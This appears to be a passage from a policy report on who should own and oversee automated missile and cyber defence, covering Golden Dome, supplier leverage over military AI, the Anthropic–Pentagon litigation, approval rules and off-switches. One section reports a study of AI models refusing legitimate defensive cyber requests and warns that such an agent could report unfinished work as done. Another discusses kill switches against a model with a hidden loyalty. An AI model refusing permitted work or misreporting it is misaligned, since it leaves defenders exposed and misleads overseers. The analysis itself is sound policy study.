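Canada refused to join the American missile defence system in 2005. In October 2025, the political scientist James Fergusson told members of parliament that Canada had lifted its restrictions on air and missile defence that July. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence's *Evidence* (2025), he warned that the Pentagon had assigned Golden Dome to US Space Command, which has no Canadian partner equivalent to NORAD. If NORAD didn't gain authority over missile defence, he said, the United States would control Canada's protection and Canada would be "in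 the dark". However, the task force preparing the shield belongs to NORTHCOM, whose commander also leads NORAD, which may help Canada but doesn't give it a vote.

Canada has still not joined. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in February 2026 that Canada would take part if the project served its interests. President Trump had earlier put the price of joining at $61 billion. Canada is improving the sensors a shield would need. In June it signed agreements for an Australian radar that bounces signals off the upper atmosphere to see beyond the horizon, according to Defense News' *Canada to plug surveillance gaps with Aussie over-the-horizon radar* (2026).

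Political relations between the US and Canada have got much worse this year. In May the Pentagon suspended its participation in the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, a forum for senior officials that dates from 1940. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a classified memo restricting military contacts with Canada. According to Newsday's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026), senators say the memo mainly affects informal contacts such as conferences, and the Pentagon says NORAD and intelligence sharing will continue as before. Global News' *Can’t explain thinking behind Pentagon’s Canada ‘fact sheet,’ McGuinty says* (2026) reports that days later the Pentagon said in a "fact sheet" that Canada's defence spending had limited its contribution to protecting the continent.

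NORAD has survived all this so far, which supports having a joint command with a treaty, a shared headquarters and daily work. But NORAD can't settle political disputes. CSIS's *The Politics and Repercussions of Washington’s Permanent Joint Board on Defense Pause* argues that the suspended board did that job by letting officials speak frankly when the countries disagreed over Iraq in 2003 and missile defence in 2005. A joint command needs such a forum, and its founders should make it hard for one member to suspend the forum.

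Canada has something to bargain with. VanHerck points out that missiles from Russia, China or North Korea would all take the short route over the Arctic, which makes Canadian territory valuable for radars and interceptors. That route also means debris from an interception could fall on Canadians. Before offering sites, Canada could ask for a say in the protected list and the rules for intercepting over its land.

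### When an independent body has one sponsor

An independent public body seems the most neutral owner, but it still needs money. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that different companies can refer to the same flaw in their scanners and patches. Defenders in many countries, including rivals of the United States, rely on it. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

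In April 2025 MITRE warned that this funding was about to run out. For about a day, nobody knew whether the programme would continue. CISA then extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. Some board members announced a new CVE Foundation to take over the programme. According to Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), they said that board members had long worried about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource with a single government sponsor.

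CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The European Union has launched its own database of flaws, and some companies have reserved blocks of CVE numbers. But even board members can't see the details of the new contract, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*.

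These changes make another sudden lapse less likely, but the programme still depends on one government. The European database gives defenders an alternative, though the two lists may describe the same flaw differently. The programme would be more secure if several governments committed money for years at a time and none paid more than, say, 30 per cent. Any one of them could then leave without closing the programme. The contract should also be public, because users can't judge a body's independence if they don't know what its sponsor can demand.

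### Comparing the four owners

| Owner | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Likely bias | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One military service or agency | Fast, if its authority covers the whole area | High | Clear from outside, but it may investigate itself | Its own missions, bases and habits | Low: one chain of command |
| Political office | Slow for single decisions, fast if it sets rules beforehand | Low | Direct, if voters can learn what it decided | Supporters, headlines and elections | Low: one leader and loyal appointees |
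| Joint or binational command | Fast under agreed rules, slow to change them | High | Split between governments | The member that supplies the most | Fairly high: officers answer to different governments |
| Independent public body | Fast for automatic blocking, untested for weapons | High in a narrow field | Weak unless it publishes its decisions | Its sponsor and its profession | Depends on its funding and appointments |

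The right choice depends mostly on what the system does and whose territory it covers:

- **A military service or agency** suits a system that fires weapons within one country, where minutes matter and crews need constant practice. Civilians should set its criteria and thresholds, and outsiders should investigate its failures. If it protects civilian networks, it shouldn't also break into foreign ones.
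- **A political office** suits decisions that can wait for debate, such as the purpose of the system, the relative cost of each kind of mistake and the conditions for switching to automatic fire. It shouldn't choose individual targets or edit the protected list during a crisis.
- **A joint command** suits neighbours who face the same attacks and already trust each other enough to share radar data. It works best when every member contributes something that the others need, because a member that contributes nothing has little power to object.
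- **An independent public body** suits services that many parties use and that don't involve force, such as lists of software flaws or automatic blocking of malicious addresses. It needs several sponsors and published rules. In the United States, the president's constitutional role as commander in chief makes it a poor candidate to control interceptors.

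## Limiting the power of suppliers

Companies will write much of the software in an automated defence system, whichever body owns it, and some will keep the power to change it. Suppose a supplier trains its model never to recommend firing on a boat with people aboard. A commander facing a crewed boat packed with explosives would then get no recommendation to fire, because of a rule the owner never approved.

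### How a company governs a system it doesn't own

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways an AI supplier can shape military decisions without any formal authority. The most visible is the usage policy, meaning the restrictions that the supplier writes into the contract or trains into the model.

Changes between versions of a model are harder to notice. An owner may set its engagement threshold at 9 per cent after checking that about 9 in 100 tracks with that score are hostile. If a new version of the model scores the same tracks at 6 per cent, the system will stop responding to them, even though nobody has changed the threshold.

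A supplier can also threaten to withdraw or delay its service, or to raise the price. It rarely has to carry out the threat, since an owner that needs a year to find a replacement will concede a lot to keep the service running.

A supplier also has an advantage when it can see records that others can't. If only the supplier can see why its model held back a warning, investigators have to rely on it for the explanation, even when they may be investigating the supplier itself.

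Finally, the customer may gradually adapt to the supplier. Analysts who can't get answers from a model about certain malicious programs stop asking, and after a few years their training no longer covers those programs. The supplier's policy then becomes the customer's without anyone deciding that it should. Wei and Shu attribute all five routes to ordinary commercial practice and don't assume bad intent.

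### What the owner should keep

Wei and Shu's answer is "decision sovereignty", which means that the state keeps control of six elements of any decision that AI supports.

| Element | What the owner controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A model's summary of intelligence may raise the alert level but may not start a launch |
| Routing | Which model or person handles each task, and what takes over if one fails | Tracks go to a second model if the first stops responding |
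| Version | When to install, keep or reverse a new version | Nobody changes the model during an attack |
| Constraints | When the system refuses a task or refers it to someone senior | The owner's rules for airliners apply to every supplier's model |
| Audit | The logs, and the records of where data came from | Investigators can replay a decision without asking the supplier |
| Action | Final approval | A named officer, or a rule that the officer signed, authorises the launch |

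The design arranges these controls in six layers. The first takes in data and records its source and uncertainty. The second contains the suppliers' models, which analyse the data and which the owner can replace. The third, which belongs to the state, chooses between models, checks their confidence and switches to a fallback when necessary. The fourth applies the owner's restrictions and sends difficult cases to a person. The fifth blocks any serious action until a designated person or institution authorises it. The sixth keeps the logs and lets the owner return quickly to an earlier version.

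In a port's missile defence, a company's model might estimate that a track has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile. The state's own software would then compare that figure with the threshold, check the protected list and assign an interceptor.

Wei and Shu did not test their design, and they left out how its layers would work internally because they treat those methods as trade secrets. The design does not let a model's output trigger a weapon directly, and it requires people to review recommendations first. Those reviews take more time than missile defence allows. An owner with five minutes would have to replace most of them with rules approved earlier. The model's probability would then trigger the launch whenever it crossed the threshold, so the supplier would regain much of its influence. The owner can limit that influence by checking the probabilities of every new version against recorded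 tracks.

The design also protects the state from its suppliers but has no safeguards to stop the state from harming the public. The lack of such safeguards was central to the biggest dispute so far between a government and an AI supplier.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

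Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current models aren't reliable enough to run weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, although such weapons may eventually prove critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government may legally buy data about people and AI can assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

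In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI must permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential.

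Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a memorandum dated 2 March, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions.

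The two sides gave different accounts of that demand. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum, declared that Anthropic had told negotiators in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never wanted a role in operational decisions. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the case, quotes contract language that Heck said the company had offered, disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful decisions. Both accounts could be true, because a company might regard granting exceptions by telephone as flexibility, while a commander facing an incoming missile would regard having to call as a veto.

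### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. It also found that the statute covered only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

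The court found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what users ask it. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The contract limited the model's use for surveillance and weapons, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits. By the time the court made these findings, the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door.

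On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinion. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not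 the company's speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation remains in force.

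The courts disagreed partly because they considered different stages of a model's development and use. The California court considered a copy already in use, which the supplier can't touch. The appeals court gave weight to training and future updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An owner that holds its own copy can stop the supplier from interfering with the current system, but later versions will still contain whatever the supplier chose to put in them.

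The appeals court's reading describes the power of suppliers accurately, but it does little to identify which suppliers are dangerous. The National Law Review points out that the reading could also cover a company that sends out software updates or cuts off customers who don't pay. Almost every supplier of an automated defence system would fit that description.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

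The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that other checks may disappear once machines replace soldiers who could refuse an illegal order. Amodei made the related point that autonomous weapons lack the judgement of professional troops. A supplier may also know better than a general how its model fails. And "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard when the government that wants to use the system also interprets the law, or when the law doesn't yet address what the system can do.

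Voters can't dismiss a supplier's executives. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a technology can endanger an operation even if the company intends no sabotage. A supplier's limit on the use of its technology can also cover more than intended. Read literally, Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon would include a missile defence in automatic mode, so a contract for such a defence would have to state whether the limit applied.

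The government's side has the better argument about who should decide in the long run. A company can abandon its principles when it needs revenue, and another company with worse principles may hold the next contract. Legislators should therefore write the important limits into law. Until they do, a supplier's limits are better than nothing if they are public, cover whole categories of use and don't require anyone to telephone the supplier during an attack.

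The owner must also be able to replace the supplier. A replaceable supplier can publicly object to a use, but it can't leave a city undefended. This works only if the government lets the supplier leave without punishing it. If every contract must permit any lawful use and a company that refuses risks being blacklisted, no supplier would object, even if the government bought from ten of them.

### Models that refuse to help defenders

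Limits can also block work that the supplier never meant to prevent. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised exercise in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. It examined responses from three models released in 2024, and counted an answer as a refusal if it declined the task, deflected it or gave only vague advice.

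The models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests to strengthen a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest.

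Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8 per cent of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. Defenders may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something sensitive, but removing the mention from the same requests still cut refusals to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, so training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include the claim.

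Developers have replaced all three models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. An automated defence may have no one to reword a refused request, and it could leave a machine exposed while reporting the job as finished. Before installing a new version, an owner should run several hundred of its own past tasks through it and count the refusals. The owner should also give the model a verified way to recognise authorised work, such as a signed credential, because anyone can type a claim that their work is authorised.

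### Starlink and Kaspersky

Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since Russia invaded in 2022. That September Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend it, but he refused because he feared that Russia would escalate. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had separately ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

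Musk may have judged the risk of escalation correctly, but Ukraine's commanders learned the limits of their own system in the middle of an operation. An owner that depends on someone else's satellites should get a written map of where the service will work, and minimum notice before the supplier changes that coverage. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which put at least part of the service on agreed terms.

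In 2017 the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky responded by trying to persuade its customers that it was neutral. It moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where governments could read its source code and rebuild the software to check that it matched what customers had installed.

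In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned new sales of Kaspersky's software to anyone in the country, and then banned updates too. Its main concern was what Russia could compel the company to do, for example send out malicious software or withhold updates. Opening the code to reviewers can't rule out that risk, because antivirus software constantly receives new detection rules, and reviewers can't inspect rules that haven't been written yet. When Kaspersky left the US market, some American customers found that their antivirus program had removed itself and installed another company's product, which showed how much power an update channel gives a supplier.

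Kaspersky's measures would be more useful to an owner that also controlled the updates. If the owner's staff could hold, test and install each update, the supplier's nationality would matter less. It would still matter in an emergency that left no time for testing.

### Making suppliers replaceable

Wei and Shu propose testing any purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An owner needs four things to pass this test.

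An automated defence system needs several suppliers whose products use different underlying models. If two companies build their products on the same model or run them in the same data centre, one fault could stop both. The system's owner should therefore make each company disclose what its product depends on.

To limit suppliers' power, the state needs open interfaces, which are published formats that let any company's product exchange data with the rest of the system. The state's software should receive every track in the same format, whichever model scored it. Wei and Shu add that allies could then use different models and still work together, as long as they agreed on formats for constraints, logs and approvals.

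The owner of an automated defence system should keep a tested copy of each model on computers that the supplier can't reach, so that the supplier can't change it. The owner should install a new version only after testing it against recorded attacks, and should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

The owner also needs to rehearse switching to its second supplier, because without a test it can't be sure that supplier is able to take over. Once or twice a year, it could disconnect its main supplier during an exercise without warning the operators. It would measure how long the switch took and how many simulated attacks got through in the meantime.

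### Who should build Golden Dome's decision layer

These choices are still open for much of Golden Dome. The Missile Defense Agency has qualified more than 2,400 companies to compete for work under SHIELD, a ten-year contract with a ceiling of $151 billion. Gopalaswamy and Dant found that the awards so far had paid for things such as interceptors and launches. They found no awards for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon, or for a way to test those rules.

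They argue that no single main contractor should own this decision layer. The layer needs data from every company's sensors and the performance limits of every company's weapons, so its owner would have leverage over the government, and the owner's failure could bring down the whole shield. A company that also sold interceptors would be tempted to write the software to favour its own when two interceptors were equally likely to hit. Even a slight preference would bring in orders for years.

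Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to specify the decision layer as a component with open interfaces and hire a vendor-neutral integrator, a company that makes everyone else's equipment work together. They write from an industry viewpoint and say that contractors already on SHIELD exist to do this work, so some of their colleagues may benefit from the advice. The argument is still sound, but the integrator would become a powerful supplier too, because it would see everyone's data and write the connections between their systems.

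The United States has tried powerful integrators before. The Army put Boeing and a partner in charge of integrating Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles, drones and networks. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 after years of rising costs. By then Congress had restricted integrators' direct financial interests in the systems they oversaw. Golden Dome's integrator should accept the same restriction. The government should also own the code and the interface specifications, replace the integrator through open competition every few years, and employ enough engineers to notice if the integrator favours someone.

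### What replaceability costs

A second supplier costs money even if the owner never needs it. Suppose an owner has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its main supplier, and finding and testing a replacement would take 180 days, the time the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude from its systems. Its defence would be weakened for an average of 0.05 × 180 = 9 days a year. If the owner has rehearsed switching to a second supplier and the switch takes two days, the average falls to 0.1 days. Avoiding almost nine days a year is probably worth a lot to a capital city's missile defence, but may not justify doubling a small hospital's security budget. The hospital could instead keep a simple fallback, such as blocking known malicious addresses and calling an analyst.

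Limiting suppliers' power can weaken security. Each extra supplier, like each extra owner, gives attackers more to try. Fixed versions go out of date, which is particularly dangerous in network defence, where attackers change their methods every week. The owner can reduce this problem by keeping the model fixed but updating detection rules more often, in stages. A common format may also discard details that only the best model provides, and the second-best model may miss attacks that the best would have caught. An owner should measure the gap between the two models before splitting real work between them, and keep the weaker one on standby if the gap is large.

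An owner that can't afford to make everything replaceable should start with the decision layer, the software that scores tracks and assigns weapons. Nobody can swap a radar or a battery of interceptors in two days, but the owner can at least inspect such equipment after delivery. The software is easier to replace if the first contract required open interfaces. The owner has the most bargaining power before signing that contract, because afterwards the supplier can charge for every change.

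## Dividing authority over the system

An owner that can replace its suppliers may still misuse the system. If one office writes and changes the rules and also turns automatic fire on and off, whoever runs it could move a rival's city to the bottom of the protected list and turn on automatic fire the same day. Splitting these powers between several people makes this harder. Most of the powers don't have to be used during an attack, so the owner can require many approvals for slow decisions. A missile that arrives in five minutes leaves no time for a committee to meet, so fast responses can follow rules that people approved earlier.

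### Writing, changing, activating and stopping

One workable division looks like this:

| Power | Time available | Who could hold it | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules, such as the relative cost of each kind of mistake | Months | The legislature | A vote |
| Change settings under those rules, such as the protected list | Days, or hours in an emergency | Five office-holders from different institutions | Three of the five |
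| Activate automatic fire | Hours in a slow crisis, seconds in a surprise attack | The commander and a civilian official | Both, or a trigger that the five approved earlier |
| Stop automatic fire | Seconds | Any senior officer on watch | One |

Each power needs its own command, because otherwise an order meant only to prepare a weapon can activate it. ARI, an American AI policy group, notes that after the Tornado shootdown the Army put Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before a missile could launch. An order to "ready" the launchers then activated them, and a missile killed a US Navy pilot in 2003.

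The division also needs legal protection, since anyone who can abolish it can take all four powers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) points out that only a Pentagon directive governs American autonomous weapons, which the government could rescind at any time. The paper suggests putting limits into the defence bill that Congress has to pass every year.

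### Who decides when Golden Dome becomes automatic

Guetlein has said that Golden Dome could move from "100% human-in-the-loop" towards automation, but his statement leaves open who would decide when. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who compare the arrangement to a slider, also ask which engagements the system would refuse in automatic mode, how it would treat a track that could be either a launch or debris, and what would happen once an adversary learns what moves the slider.

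An adversary that knew what makes the shield switch to automatic fire could stage a few launches that look like the start of an attack, wait for the switch, and then send decoys to use up the shield's interceptors. It could also keep a real attack just small enough that the shield would still wait for human approval.

Maj. Gen. Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, has called for an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's first large tests, in August, concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons.

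The owner could set the mode separately for each kind of weapon and target. A single slider for the whole shield would be too crude, because its weapons don't all have the same time to act. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is long enough to telephone a few officials. But an interceptor in orbit can reach that missile only while the missile's motor is burning, which lasts a few minutes. Interceptors in orbit might therefore fire automatically at ballistic missiles, while a person had to approve every shot at an aircraft.

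In a slow crisis, the commander and a civilian official could jointly activate automatic fire if they had the evidence the rules require. Their decision would expire after perhaps 12 hours unless both renewed it. A surprise attack needs a trigger written in advance. The system might switch itself to automatic fire for 30 minutes if satellites and ground radars, run by different organisations, both confirmed at least five launches towards the country. The actual launch threshold should stay secret, and inspectors with security clearance should test the trigger against simulated feints.

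### Public warnings and the five-second rule

Israel already issues public warnings without anyone approving each one, and the engagement threshold formula shows why that is reasonable. If failing to warn people is 1,000 times as bad as sending them to a shelter unnecessarily, the system should sound the alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Having a person check each alarm would delay warnings and prevent very little harm.

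For lethal weapons, ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. This would make human approval the default, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

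ARI chose five seconds because research suggests that people need at least about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and an operator with thirty tracks on a screen may need longer. ARI also says that operators can't really override the machine when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Tornado shootdown. A five-second minimum might therefore have changed nothing there. ARI accepts that, as well as time, operators need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

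The exemption matters most for missile defence, and it should depend on the number of targets as well as their speed. One operator can take five seconds to approve firing at a single missile that arrives in five minutes. Approving thirty such shots one after another would take 150 seconds, half the flight, and sixty would take all of it. The real limit is lower, because detecting each missile and reaching it with an interceptor also take time. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers only 83 metres in five seconds, so a base facing one drone does not need an exemption, though a base facing a swarm might.

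### How many people should approve

Slower decisions can require m-of-n approval, meaning that at least m of n designated people or bodies must approve an order. Suppose five people share the power to change the protected list. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, through bribery, threats or stolen credentials, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when needed. For now, assume that these risks are independent.

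If three of the five must approve, a wrongful change needs at least three compromised approvers. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.11 per cent.

Adding the chances of four or five brings the total to about 0.12 per cent. A proper change fails if at least three people are unreachable, and the same method gives a 0.86 per cent chance of that.

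| Rule | Wrongful approval | Failure to approve |
|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five approvers makes both wrongful approval and failure to approve proper changes less likely than relying on a single approver. Requiring all five almost eliminates wrongful approval, but the group would then fail to approve 41 per cent of proper changes. Compromised approvers can also refuse proper changes. If they always did, the share that a three-of-five group fails to approve would rise from 0.86 to 2.4 per cent.

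The independence assumption matters more than any of these figures. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a common-cause failure compromises all five people at once, the chance of wrongful approval rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1 per cent, roughly 18 times as high as before. Halving each person's own risk would then lower the total only to about 2.0 per cent, whereas halving the shared risk would lower it to 1.1 per cent.

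Before adding more approvers, an owner should therefore check what the existing ones have in common. Five officials may behave like a single approver if one president can dismiss them all, or if they see the evidence only through the same AI model's summary. Different bodies should appoint the approvers, who should use separate communication channels and be able to check the original sensor data.

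### Forethought's rules for autonomous weapons

Forethought suggests several rules to stop anyone from using autonomous weapons in a coup. It presents them as preliminary, and each has a weakness when applied to air defence.

Under one proposal, lower-ranking officers would each command a small group of weapons, so a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Officers do sometimes refuse orders, as Forethought notes South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. But batteries that defend the same city have to coordinate, or three may fire at one missile while another gets through. Shared software could assign targets while each officer kept the power to withhold a battery, although an attacker who took control of that software could still misdirect all the batteries.

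Several people would have to approve an order to a large group of weapons that must act together, and a bigger change of objective would need more approvers. Getting approval takes time. A plotter could also avoid the requirement by splitting a large operation into small orders, so the rule should count all the weapons that one person has committed over a whole day.

Courts are better suited to reviewing the rules, the protected list and any extension of automatic fire than to vetoing unlawful orders, because no judge can hear a case while a missile is in flight. A judge who can't see how the system works may simply trust the military, as Israel's High Court did in the dispute over Iron Dome's map, so the judges would need security clearance and access to the system's records.

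More tentatively, Forethought suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and AI systems, but only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising. A national missile defence has to work over its own territory, so under this rule someone would have to decide who counts as a foreign invader. A president could claim that a rebellious army unit was working for another country. Limiting the kind of target is more practical. The system could fire automatically at missiles and uncrewed drones, but never at an aircraft that might carry people.

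People should be able to shut the weapons down remotely with a hard-coded off-switch that works even if the AI model doesn't follow orders. This would help against a model with a secret loyalty, but it gives an enemy a new target. Jamming can block a switch that works by sending a radio signal, and it can disarm the country if the weapons shut down whenever a signal stops. One compromise is that a weapons battery that loses the signal goes back to needing its local crew's approval to fire. A complete shutdown should need approval from several people, because plotters could otherwise switch off the units that might resist them.

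Forethought wants many independent teams to test automated defence systems before deployment, because even rules against breaking the law or firing within their own country may have dangerous exceptions.

### Nuclear keys

American nuclear forces show that a launch can require several people and still be quick. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure for Minuteman missiles at a Cold War control centre. Two officers had to turn their keys together, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an aircraft. The crew could finish its part in less than five minutes.

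The design limits both kinds of failure in the approval table. Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that one crew can't launch alone, and that several centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. At Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, any of 14 other centres can take over if one fails, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. Even so, a hardware fault there in October 2010 cut normal communications with 50 missiles for most of an hour.

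These rules require more than one person to carry out a launch, but the president alone decides whether to order it. The crews can check that an order is authentic, but not whether it is wise. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Maj. Harold Hering, who had asked how a missile officer could know that an order came from a sane president. Two-person rules protect against a rogue officer, but the owner has to divide the decision itself to protect against a rogue leader.

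Dual-key arrangements gave two governments control over different parts of the same weapon. Britain owned and crewed the Thor nuclear missiles on its territory from the late 1950s, while an American force kept custody of the warheads, as a minister explained in Hansard (1983). Canada later had a similar arrangement for the Bomarc, a nuclear-armed missile for shooting down bombers. American custodians held the key to each launcher, and no Canadian could enter the building where they maintained the warheads, according to *Secrets of the BOMARC* (2014).

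The Cuban missile crisis tested divided control in Britain and Canada. Twigg and Scott (2000) found that Britain's Thor missiles were at a high state of readiness. Canada's two Bomarc squadrons had no warheads, because the Canadian and American governments had not yet made the formal agreement that *The Missing Essential Part* (2014) describes. Time magazine called the Bomarcs "as useless as spitballs" and reported that Canada refused to let American fighter squadrons move to forward bases on its territory. A defence under divided control can be ready for a crisis, but only if the partners agree on the terms beforehand.

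### The keys to the internet's root

A civilian example is a closer model for an automated defence. The internet's domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses, and computers use a cryptographic key to check that its top level, the root, is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, uses the key in a public ceremony about four times a year. Volunteers from different countries hold the credentials needed to use the key, and at least three of the seven assigned to a site must take part. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony online.

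Each ceremony normally approves about three months of signatures in advance, so computers can check the directory in a fraction of a second without waiting for the volunteers. An air defence system could work the same way. Several people would approve a set of rules for the next three months, and the system would run only a version they had signed.

In 2020 the pandemic kept many of the volunteers away at the same time. Some sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff and took part by video, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. The directory kept working, but ICANN's staff temporarily held keys that the rules normally kept apart. An owner should write its emergency procedure in advance, naming the substitutes and saying when their powers end.

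### Rival forces and civil war

A government could go further and give separate defence systems to rival armed organisations, so that none could seize power unopposed. Rulers have long done this with presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside the military's command. Political scientists call it counterbalancing.

De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but doesn't reduce the number of attempts. The odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin describes the data, from 110 countries over fifty years, behind a later book on the subject. She argues that soldiers resent the new force, and that having several forces makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

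The cause of the extra attempts is uncertain. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that De Bruin couldn't rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. New militias and intelligence services preceded more attempts, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, so the results may not carry over to an established democracy.

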